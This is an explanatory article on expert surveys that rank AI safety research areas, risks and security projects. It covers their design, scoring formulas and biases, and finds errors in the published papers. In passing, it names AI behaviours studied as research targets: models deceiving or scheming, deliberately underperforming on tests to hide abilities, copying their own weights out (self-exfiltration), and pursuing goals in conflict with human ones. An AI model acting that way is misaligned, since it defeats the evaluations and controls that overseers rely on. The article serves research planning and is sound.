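# Expert surveys for ranking AI safety research priorities: design, rating procedures and known biases

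## What is a research-priority survey, and why ask experts?

A research-priority survey is a questionnaire in which experts rate a list of research areas against fixed criteria. The organisers then combine the ratings into a ranking. Most of its readers are foundations and government agencies deciding what to fund, and researchers choosing what to work on next. Health researchers have their own version, the CHNRI method (named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative). In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, the first survey to rank a broad list of technical areas appeared only in May 2025.

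A foundation with $10 million for AI safety research might have a list of a hundred areas it could support, such as testing whether a language model could help someone build a biological weapon, or monitoring AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A health ministry choosing between two vaccines could compare trial results, but the foundation has no comparable evidence. Most of the catastrophes it hopes to prevent have not happened, the research may take years to have an effect, and nobody can observe what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

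O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Expert Survey* that, without a comparative list, money and attention may flow to the most visible labs and the prevailing research styles, and crowd out less publicised work that would do more good. The foundation would run this risk if it simply backed whoever is already well known. To avoid it, O'Brien and colleagues collect the judgement of many researchers in a form that allows comparison.

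### One response, from invitation to ranking

In a survey by O'Brien and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, 53 experts rated subsets of 105 research areas. We can illustrate the procedure with an imaginary participant who studies interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained model.

The survey's organisers first drew up a taxonomy, an organised list of the areas they wanted people to rate. For each area, they picked out key publications and emailed invitations to the first authors. Most invitees never replied, so the ratings come from the minority who did.

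The online form opens with the broad categories of the taxonomy, and she ticks the ones she knows. As a rater, she then reads a short description of each area in those categories and responds to two statements about it. The first, which measures importance, is that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The second, which measures tractability, is that about $10 million of extra money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. She answers on a five-step Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". She may also answer "I don't know" or skip an area.

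The organisers turn each expert's answers into numbers from 1 to 5 and average them across experts. Suppose three people rated one area 5, 4 and 4 for importance and 4, 4 and 3 for tractability. The means are 4.33 and 3.67. IAPS multiplied the two means to get a "promise score", here 15.9 out of 25, and sorted the areas by that score. If the person who gave a 5 for importance had given a 3, the score would have been 13.4.

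Some organisers add neglectedness, meaning how little money or effort an area already receives. They reason that a tenth team on a problem usually adds less than the first. Organisers can ask raters about neglectedness or count existing projects themselves.

Our interpretability researcher answers once and never learns what the others thought. In a Delphi study, she would answer in several rounds, reading the group's anonymous ratings and reasons in between, and could change her mind. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three such rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They consider the method well suited to AI risk because data on many of the risks are scarce and the situation changes quickly. Anonymity reduces the influence of well-known participants, and repeated rounds remove disagreements that arise only because someone misread a definition.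 However, busy people must respond more than once.

### How dangerous, how valuable, how much per dollar

Organisers can ask how dangerous a risk is, how valuable it would be to solve a research problem, or how much an extra dollar spent on the problem would achieve. These questions sound alike, and readers of survey results easily confuse them, but the answers can differ completely.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assess the danger from 24 risks by spreading probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses). For "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", the mean probability of catastrophic harm within five years was 21.5%. A funder cannot tell from this estimate which research would lower it. The experts also judged a second scenario, in which organisations adopt pragmatic mitigations, and the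 number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. This result is more useful to a funder because it suggests that much of the expected harm is avoidable, but it does not estimate costs or distinguish between lines of research.

Ratings of danger can also mix severity with likelihood. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may earn concern because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their data cannot separate these reasons.

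For the gap between value and value per unit of effort, the clearest figures come from computer security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had a workshop of 14 experts score 68 possible projects for importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts on each one. The team then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

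The "+1" stands for the new project, which the formula treats as sharing the credit equally with those already running. A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first on importance, with 46.89 on a scale that the team had stretched to run from −10 to 100, but it scored only 0.18 on cost-effectiveness. An online hub of security guidance and training material scored only 8.75 for importance but 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, the highest of all. Dividing each importance score by its cost-effectiveness score gives a divisor of about 260 for the deterrence strategy and just under 4 for the hub. This difference outweighed the strategy's fivefold lead in importance. Only two areas appear in both of the published top-ten lists.

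Which list is more useful depends on who is using it. A government able to set deterrence policy has good reason to start from the importance list, while a small foundation would probably do better with the cost-effectiveness list. "Cost" in this formula means effort of every kind, including the work of getting organisations to coordinate, so the cost-effectiveness score is not strictly a measure of value per dollar.

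AI researchers seem to keep these judgements apart when asked for them separately. Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem to respondents, meaning the difficulty of getting an advanced AI system to do what people want and not merely what they literally asked for. About 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% called it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers are compatible, because a problem can be very important and still be a poor use of next year's money if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

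### What a ranking adds to an agreed list

Funders already have documents that set out research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), one of the most broadly supported, came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote a first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen earlier research agendas. The draft then went to all participants and through several rounds of revision aimed at "points of broad consensus". The final text divides technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

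That is useful to anyone who wants to know what the field contains. It also has a political weight that an anonymous survey of 53 people lacks, because its named contributors include employees of rival companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers at American and Chinese institutions, and staff of AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan, Korea and Singapore. O'Brien and colleagues cite it among several good overviews of the field, none of which ranks research directions.

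*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors now come from 13 countries, raises societal resilience to a fourth area and adds a note for policymakers on the research directions that "experts judge most urgent" in each of seven policy domains. Under cyber misuse, the priorities include harder tests of offensive ability, tools that favour defenders, monitoring of groups of AI agents, stress tests of openly released models and shared incident reporting. The note doesn't help a funder who can afford only one of these choose between them. In places the contributors do comment on what more research would add. On child safety and image-based abuse, they write that the science is comparatively mature and that the bottleneck is standards and adoption. A funder could take this as a hint that new research there would achieve less than persuading companies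 to use existing methods. But such remarks are scattered, and nobody has made them on a common scale.

A survey supplies the common scale and also leaves disagreement visible. People drafting a consensus text presumably settle disputes by softening or dropping the disputed sentences, which hides the disagreement from readers. In the data of Gekker and colleagues, the deterrence strategy ranked first on importance but was more contested than most projects. The standard deviation of its original 1–5 importance ratings was 1.12, against an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects. Confidential computing, a set of hardware protections for data in use, ranked three places lower, but its ratings were close to unanimous, with a standard deviation of only 0.52. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer confidential computing, a choice they could not make from an unranked list.

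### Surveys about "AI safety" as a whole

Far more AI researchers have answered the much broader question of whether AI safety research deserves more priority than it now gets. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, 47% thought it did. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to 524 researchers in 2019, with five answers from "much less" to "much more", and found 68% in favour. They caution that they had changed the definition of AI safety between the surveys. The 2016 definition covered research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks and not at increasing its capabilities. The 2019 definition covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which more people might well support.

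In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues went back to the 2016 definition, with one extra example for some respondents. The example made no detectable difference, and 70% favoured giving safety research more priority. So support probably did grow, and the new wording does not account for all of the change.

These surveys are now mainly of historical interest to a funder. The definition Grace and colleagues used covered interpretability, formal verification, research on long-term existential risks and policy research in a single question. A respondent who thinks interpretability is badly underfunded and policy research is a waste of money can give only one answer for both. Even 100% support would not help the foundation choose among the hundred areas on its list.

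Broad questions about worries have the same limitation, and the answers depend heavily on the exact question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses that 4,260 AI researchers gave in the summer of 2024. When asked to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3% named existential risk and about 11% named malicious use. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The two results are compatible, because a person may assign a 10% chance to catastrophe and still worry most about fraud or job losses. A journalist could present either result as the overall view of AI researchers, but neither helps decide which research to fund.

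### Why ask experts, and why hesitate

People who work in an area know what is holding it back. An interpretability researcher can tell, as outsiders mostly cannot, whether the field is short of computing power or ideas, and that determines whether another $10 million would help. The foundation also has no better option, because it must commit its money years before results could show who was right. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues argue that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but they treat those guesses as only one piece of evidence among several.

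They also acknowledge that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape what happens. This matters for rating tractability, because judging whether $10 million will bring measurable progress in two years requires a forecast, as do most judgments about importance. Averaging over many raters removes some of the error if their mistakes point in different directions, but it does not remove mistakes they all share.

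Experts can share a mistake because they have a stake in the answer. If organisers recruit people who wrote an area's best-known papers, as IAPS did, then some of those judging whether the area deserves more money would themselves receive it. O'Donovan and colleagues argue for scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial interest. However, they also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. An insider may therefore be biased but still have a more realistic sense of how much could go wrong.

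The organisers can have interests too. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and Irregular staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for top-tier security testing came second on cost-effectiveness. There is no particular reason to think the result is rigged, because the workshop participants and interviewees supplied the scores, the paper discloses the conflict in detail, and independent reviewers looked specifically for signs that it had shaped the method. Still, a reader who plans to spend money on that item should know about the connection.

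Partial knowledge is harder to deal with, because disclosure does not help. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although many were unfamiliar with specific AI safety concepts. The least concerned were also the least familiar with them. An AI expert may therefore not be competent to judge a hundred specialised areas within AI safety, and even a safety researcher will know only a few of them well.

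Organisers can ask every respondent about every research area, but many answers will be guesses. Or they can ask people only about the areas they know, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Interpretability researchers then score interpretability, and other people score hardware security. To rank the areas, organisers have to compare these scores, even though each respondent may have a different standard for a 4.

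## What did the 2025 survey of 105 research areas do and find?

O'Brien and colleagues built their list of research areas from an existing overview of the field, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Krueger and colleagues, 2024). It identifies 18 open problems with large language models (LLMs) and poses more than 200 research questions about them. The problems concern scientific understanding of the models, methods for developing and deploying them, and "sociotechnical" challenges, meaning how the technology and society affect each other. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to compare a single type of intervention, so they left out sociotechnical questions, policy and governance. They gave priority to work on a model itself or on its immediate surroundings, such as monitoring tools and the hardware it runs on.

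In late October and November 2024, the team discussed the draft list one-on-one with about 15 experts, who proposed additions, deletions and rewordings. The team decided which proposals to accept, and acknowledges that its judgement may have biased the selection. In December, a small group of experts tried out the questionnaire, and their comments led to clearer scales and descriptions. The finished taxonomy had 20 categories, each with three to seven sub-areas, and respondents rated these 105 sub-areas as the survey's research areas. They later suggested 16 more that they thought were missing.

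### 515 invitations, 53 respondents

On 21 December 2024, O'Brien and colleagues contacted 470 researchers, mainly people who had written key papers in each area. They sent three reminders in January. Early replies included few people in some categories, so on 22 February they invited 45 more specialists in those categories. The survey closed on 4 March 2025.

Of the 515 people invited, 53 assessed at least one area, a response rate of 10.3% rather than the 10.6% printed in the paper. The true rate among invitees may be lower, because colleagues may have forwarded the survey to some respondents. The team had hoped for more replies and asks readers to treat the survey as "one piece of evidence among many".

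Of the 43 people who answered the demographic questions, about half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits. Only one person worked mainly for a government. About 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main field, and 7% gave public policy or governance. The most common length of experience was five to ten years.

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, a mean of 10.3 per respondent (546 ÷ 53) and 5.2 per area (546 ÷ 105). The paper gives the 5.2 figure in a sentence about respondents, so readers could easily mistake it for the mean number of areas each person rated. The assessments were spread very unevenly across areas, with 16 raters for one area and too few for a ranking in 29 others.

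### What respondents saw

Respondents read on the opening page that their answers would help foundations and government agencies decide what to fund, and that each category they chose would take about ten minutes. They only had to rate one category. Rating the full list would have taken more than three hours, which few busy researchers would have agreed to. The software randomised the order of items so that no area benefited from always coming first.

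O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm in the importance statement as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. That statement covered putting solutions into practice as well as finding them. The tractability statement, about an extra $10 million over two years, set no threshold for "significant" progress, so respondents decided for themselves what counted.

The importance statement is conditional on the research succeeding and people using the results, so someone could strongly agree with it and still think success very unlikely. The tractability statement disadvantages long-term work, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because a ten-year project may have little to show after two years.

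Respondents could rate or skip each area. They could also comment on how to measure progress, the main obstacles and any areas missing from the list.

### The top of the ranking

These five areas had the highest promise scores in the ranking by O'Brien and colleagues. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Promise score | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
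| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

Research on emergence tries to predict which new abilities will appear as models get larger. One respondent worried that this research would also help developers build more capable models, which could offset the safety benefit. CBRN evaluations test whether a model has enough knowledge of hazardous materials to help someone cause harm, and cyber evaluations test how well it can attack or defend computer systems. The third area covers tests of whether a model can deceive people, scheme, recognise its own situation or influence people's decisions.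 The fourth aims to build automated tools that track what AI agents do.

Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involve assessing dangerous abilities. The six areas on interactions between several AI agents all placed between 7th and 18th. O'Brien and colleagues write that only one other category, domain-specific evaluations, had all its areas in the top 30, but one of that category's four areas has no rank. O'Brien and colleagues also overlooked the category on the science of evaluation, whose five areas came 6th, 14th, 22nd, 24th and 25th. Respondents' support for evaluation research was therefore somewhat broader than O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

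Four of the top five areas had only three or four raters per question, so one person's answer could move an area several places. The sixth-ranked area has firmer support, with 16 raters. It covers ways to find dangerous abilities that nobody has measured yet, or that a model hides by deliberately underperforming in tests. Its published mean and variance for tractability fit only one set of answers: twelve 4s and four 5s. For importance, seven people gave a 5, eight gave a 4 and one gave a 3, so nobody disagreed with either statement. A funder who wanted one well-supported recommendation from the survey would do better to pick this area than the top-ranked one.

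The paper also lists the 15 "most promising" areas, which are the first 15 rows of its full ranking. O'Brien and colleagues say that each has a mean of at least 4 on both questions, but safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions has a tractability of 3.86, and the mechanisms and limits of LLM reasoning has 3.50. By coincidence, exactly 15 areas do meet the threshold, but in place of those two they include transparency and communication between agents, ranked 16th, and pluralistic value alignment, ranked 19th, which aims to let an AI system accommodate several sets of values at once.

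### Important but hard to advance

Some areas scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues list the nine with the largest gaps, although their summary mentions eight:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
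| Mechanisms and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

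Six of the nine concern security. Much of this work protects a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Access control limits who can reach the weights, and work on self-exfiltration tries to stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge means finding information that a model has learned but does not report. Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal to use weaker systems to help train stronger ones by breaking hard tasks into parts that are easier to check.

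The tractability question strongly affects the ranking. Only two areas scored higher than access control on importance, but it ranked 44th overall. A government with a large budget should check an area's importance score before dismissing it because of its rank.

The summary overstates the result when it describes these nine areas as "highly important but not tractable" at the scale of $10 million and two years. Only two of them have a mean tractability score below 3, which means "neutral", and the area on LLM reasoning has 3.50. On average, respondents were unsure whether $10 million would help much. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes for security work, lasting two to five years. That may well be right, but the survey cannot confirm it because it had no question about what $100 million would achieve. A low tractability score could mean that an area needs more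 money, that it needs more time, or that nobody has a good idea of how to proceed.

### Theory near the bottom

The three lowest-ranked areas were all in the general theory of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Research on how training algorithms search for good solutions came last, with 2.00 for importance, 2.33 for tractability and a promise score of 4.67. Just above it were research on the implicit tendency of those algorithms to reach some solutions rather than others (6.22) and research on double descent (6.67), the finding that a model's errors on new data can fall, rise and then fall again as the model gets larger. A fourth area in the same category, the theoretical foundations of deep learning, ranked 68th.

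The two-year limit doesn't fully explain these results. Double descent scored 3.33 for tractability but only 2.00 for importance. Respondents were mildly optimistic that money would bring progress, but doubted that it would prevent severe harm. However, each of the four areas had just three raters. They were probably the same three people, because respondents chose whole categories.

The evidence is better for theory aimed directly at safety, where O'Brien and colleagues had 10 to 12 raters per area. Decision theory came 53rd, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) 54th, and embedded agency, which studies how an agent can reason about a world it is part of, 59th. Work on the incentives that training gives to AI systems came 71st, and work on applications of control theory came 72nd.

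O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory. This generally holds, with exceptions in both directions. The theoretical foundations of evaluation ranked 24th, with about 15 raters. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a practical method in which one AI system's judgements help train another, ranked 69th, with ten raters.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

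O'Brien and colleagues measured agreement by calculating the variance of the ratings for each of the two questions and averaging them. They then listed the five areas with the lowest average variance. The order of the list is misleading because it runs from higher to lower variance, which puts the area with the most agreement last. From most to least agreement, the areas are the search for unmeasured or hidden abilities, described above (0.29), multi-agent security (0.34), the validation of interpretability methods (0.44), evaluation methodology (0.45) and monitoring of LLM agents (0.47). The text describes evaluation methodology as having the second-lowest variance, but it has the fourth-lowest.

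All five of these areas are among the 15 highest-ranked, although O'Brien and colleagues count only four. This overlap is partly automatic, though they treat it as a pattern in expert opinion. If an area's mean rating is close to 5, few respondents can have rated it low, so agreement on a top-ranked area is weaker additional evidence than it might seem.

The most disputed area, with a combined variance of 2.80, was the design of verifiable and robust AI architectures, meaning systems built so that people can prove they will behave safely. Its mean importance was 3.92, just under "agree", but the raters were clearly split. Only two sets of answers fit the published figures. Either seven people gave a 5, two gave a 4, one gave a 2 and two gave a 1, or eight gave a 5, three gave a 2 and one gave a 1. In both cases, none of the 12 raters was neutral, and most thought that success would greatly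 reduce the risk, while three or four disagreed. The seven raters of feature and circuit analysis, which looks for the parts of a model that represent a concept or carry out a task, were split on importance in the same way.

Four of the ten most disputed areas are in the hardware and infrastructure security category, not three as the paper states. They are datacentre security, tamper-proofing, monitoring built into hardware, and chips that compute on encrypted data. A funder considering any of these should find out why experts disagree about its value. The survey did not ask people to explain their ratings, so it is little help with this, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest interviews or workshops to fill the gap.

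### The 29 areas without a rank

O'Brien and colleagues ranked an area only if at least three people had rated it on both questions. This removed 29 areas and left 76. Five whole categories disappeared:

- fairness (six areas)
- ethics (five)
- privacy (five)
- accountability (four)
- safety of systems other than LLMs, such as robots (four)

Of the other five unranked areas, four were about how LLMs learn and reason, and one was about testing whether AI systems can do AI research. The other areas in its category came second, third and fifth, so it might also have ranked highly.

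All 29 unranked areas were left out because too few people rated them, so privacy's absence from the ranking doesn't mean it scored low. This is easy to misread, especially since the paper sometimes describes a rank as "out of 105" when only 76 areas were ranked. Those 76 areas received 505 importance ratings, which leaves about 40 of the 546 assessments for the other 29, an average of fewer than two each.

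The team had spread invitations fairly evenly across categories, so the invitations do not explain the gap. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the many machine-learning academics among the respondents preferred topics popular in their own field. The framing may also have contributed, since a researcher who studies biased hiring software might see little point in a survey about events that kill more than 100 people.

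### From scores to recommendations

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that within two years funders fund independent tests of dangerous capabilities, "scalable oversight tools" and test environments for multi-agent systems. Their reasons are that all three show high promise, have strong consensus behind them and receive too little funding.

The scores support the first and third recommendations reasonably well. The second is puzzling because the five areas in the scalable oversight category came 32nd, 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th. Scalable oversight, one of the 20 categories, means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. O'Brien and colleagues may have been thinking of tools for monitoring agents, which came fourth but belong to a different category. If so, a funder who took "scalable oversight" in its usual sense would support the wrong research.

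The claim about existing funding does not come from the ratings either, since the survey had no question about how much money each area already receives. O'Brien and colleagues report that 31 respondents favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, and that five of them named a lack of funding for talented people as the main obstacle. This is relevant but weak evidence that the whole area is underfunded.

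O'Brien and colleagues also emphasise that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or 5 on both questions, and call this a strong signal for funders. But this threshold is easy to meet, because the average respondent assessed about ten areas, all in categories they had chosen, and most researchers can probably name something in their own field that deserves another $10 million. The survey was anonymous, so the team could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. In a future survey, they would like to ask respondents about their expertise and account for it in the analysis. They also consider paying participants to attract more of them.

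### Influence and later versions

The survey seems to have reached policymakers' advisers quickly. In the memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) urges the US government to fund research on emergent abilities and evaluations, hardware security, and AI agents. The memo describes hardware security in almost the same words as the survey, so the survey is a likely source. FAS cites "substantial expert consensus" on these priorities. That is fair for evaluations but, if the survey is the evidence, not for hardware security, because four of the seven areas in that category were among the ten most disputed. FAS also proposes that the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation publish an annual survey of progress and the most urgent problems.

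O'Brien and colleagues noted that new problems had emerged soon after they collected their answers, including the safety of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They hoped to update the survey continuously, but no follow-up appears to have come out. The ranking of security projects that Gekker and colleagues published in 2026 is by a different team and covers only security. In January 2026, the paper by O'Brien and colleagues still existed only in its original version of 27 May 2025. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the same survey, with the same 53 experts and 105 areas, but with "Safety" in place of "Reliability" in the title.

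The age of the answers matters most for tractability, because respondents judged what $10 million could achieve "over the next two years", a period that ends around the beginning of 2027. A foundation planning its 2027 grants would be relying on forecasts for a period that is almost over.

O'Brien and colleagues have published means and numbers of raters, along with variances for 15 areas, but not the individual answers. Other researchers therefore cannot see which areas each person rated or check whether some areas ranked higher merely because their raters were more generous.

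## How have other surveys ranked AI risks, safeguards and security work?

The IAPS team asked about research areas. In four other surveys, experts rated risks, security projects or safeguards that AI companies could adopt. The largest is the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues ran between September and November 2025 and published in June 2026.

### Severity ratings for 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues took their list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types. These range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Panelists needed two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the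 panel came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Panel members rated only the risks on which they said they had expertise. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, 34, and lack of transparency had the most, 163. The average was about 96 raters per risk, compared with 5.2 per item in the IAPS survey, even though each panel member rated slightly fewer items (about eight) than an IAPS respondent (about ten). The average was higher because the panel was five times as large and the list was less than a quarter as long. Organisers who can recruit only a few experts can still shorten the list. If 50 people each rated ten items out of 24, each item would get about 21 ratings. But a shorter list has broader categories. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their category for weapons and cyberattacks covers both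 national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools.

For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over the five levels of severity. The team described every level for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
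| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The team raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot because some AI-related harms already cost more than $10 billion a year, which left a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The columns for money and deaths also match poorly, since a loss of $200 million and the deaths of 500,000 people are both "severe". Because a risk can count as catastrophic through money alone, some experts who gave high probabilities may have been thinking of economic damage.

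Suppose an expert gives the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points. The expected severity is the average level weighted by those points, here 3.15, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. This format records uncertainty that a single rating would leave out. Someone who puts all 100 points on "substantial" and someone who splits them equally between "negligible" and "catastrophic" both have an expected severity of 3, but the second expert sees a 50% chance of catastrophe.

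The panel gave these five risks the highest mean severity, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts, not how likely the experts are to be right.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
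| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. First and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points, so the order within the table means very little.

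The choice of measure matters more. AI systems that pursue their own goals are not among the five, although the panel gave them about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the figure for false information. Raters must have put more of their points for this risk on the mild levels, which lowered the mean. Averaging the levels also gives the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" the same weight as the step from "negligible" to "minor". A funder who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes should sort the risks by the chance of catastrophe instead.

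Saeri and colleagues also used five-point scales to ask who is most exposed to each risk and who is most responsible for addressing it. They counted answers to these questions as a consensus if at least 90% fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell on the median itself. (Their supplement gives the second threshold as 50%.) The panel mostly agreed that users and the affected public are highly exposed, and that developers of general-purpose AI are highly responsible. The rule does not apply to severity, because experts answered that question with a spread of probabilities instead of a single rating. The severity ranking therefore reflects an average of their answers, which does not imply consensus, and Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is.

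One of the 24 risk types, the welfare of AI systems themselves, did not fit the scale because none of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system. Experts who tried to rate this risk found the question hard to interpret. The team left the results out of its main charts and warns readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

### Severity without tractability

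Mean severity ratings for all 24 risks were between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower in the panel's scenario that assumed "pragmatic mitigations" than in its other scenario. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the larger falls: these risks may be more tractable, mitigation may already be under way, or high estimates may have more room to drop. They cannot tell which is correct, so a funder cannot use the comparison to determine which risks are easiest to reduce.

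Differences in starting probability do not fully expline which risks fell most. The probability for competitive dynamics started about five percentage points below that for dangerous capabilities but fell just as far, by more than half. However, the scenario assumes that governments and companies make an effort, and getting them to do so may be most of the problem in a dangerous race. The team also left the mitigations undefined, so one expert may have imagined a safety standard and another an international treaty.

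Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk is. They acknowledge that their ranking reflects perceived danger, not a cost-benefit analysis, and suggest a separate Delphi study of mitigations to fill the gap. On the project's website, however, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* introduces five comments from panel members as "expert views on the tractability of the most severe harms", although nobody on the panel rated tractability. The comments explain why some people expect these risks to persist.

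### Two rankings of security projects

Gekker and colleagues, mainly from Irregular and the research organisation RAND, did try to account for the effort projects would take. More than 20 experts contributed in different roles. The team invited 30 senior people to an initial interview, and the five who accepted helped draw up a list of 60 possible projects. The 14 workshop participants, half of them from industry, proposed more, and the team had 68 after removing duplicates. Participants individually scored each project for importance, then discussed their reasons in small groups. Seven experts later estimated effort in individual video calls of about an hour.

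The team converted importance scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which matched the descriptions in its scoring guide. This uneven spacing makes sense if the best projects are many times more valuable than average ones. But a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s, which is risky with so few raters.

The national deterrence strategy ranked first with a published average of 46.89, which fits only one set of answers: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2. Participants could skip projects, and evidently only nine of the 14 rated this one. If one person had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have been 36.89 and it would have ranked seventh.

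The cost-effectiveness ranking is even more fragile at the top, where the online hub of security guidance ranks first because of one participant's rating. The published mean and standard deviations again fit only one set of answers: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The single 5 supplies 100 of the project's 105 points. Had that person given a 4, the hub's importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33, too low for the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

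As with the deterrence strategy and the hub, the importance and cost-effectiveness lists differ mainly because of how much effort projects need and how much work already exists. The ten most important projects all scored between 35 and 47 for importance, but their combined divisors for effort and existing work ranged from about 21 (protocols to audit AI companies) to roughly 2,000 (confidential computing). The appendix on methods does not give the scale for effort, so readers cannot tell how much of that difference comes from difficulty and how much from existing work.

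Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) plausibly explains the pattern. The most cost-effective projects are shared foundations that the field lacks, such as common resources, assessment protocols and incident response plans. The most important projects tend to need government action, large institutions or deep technical research.

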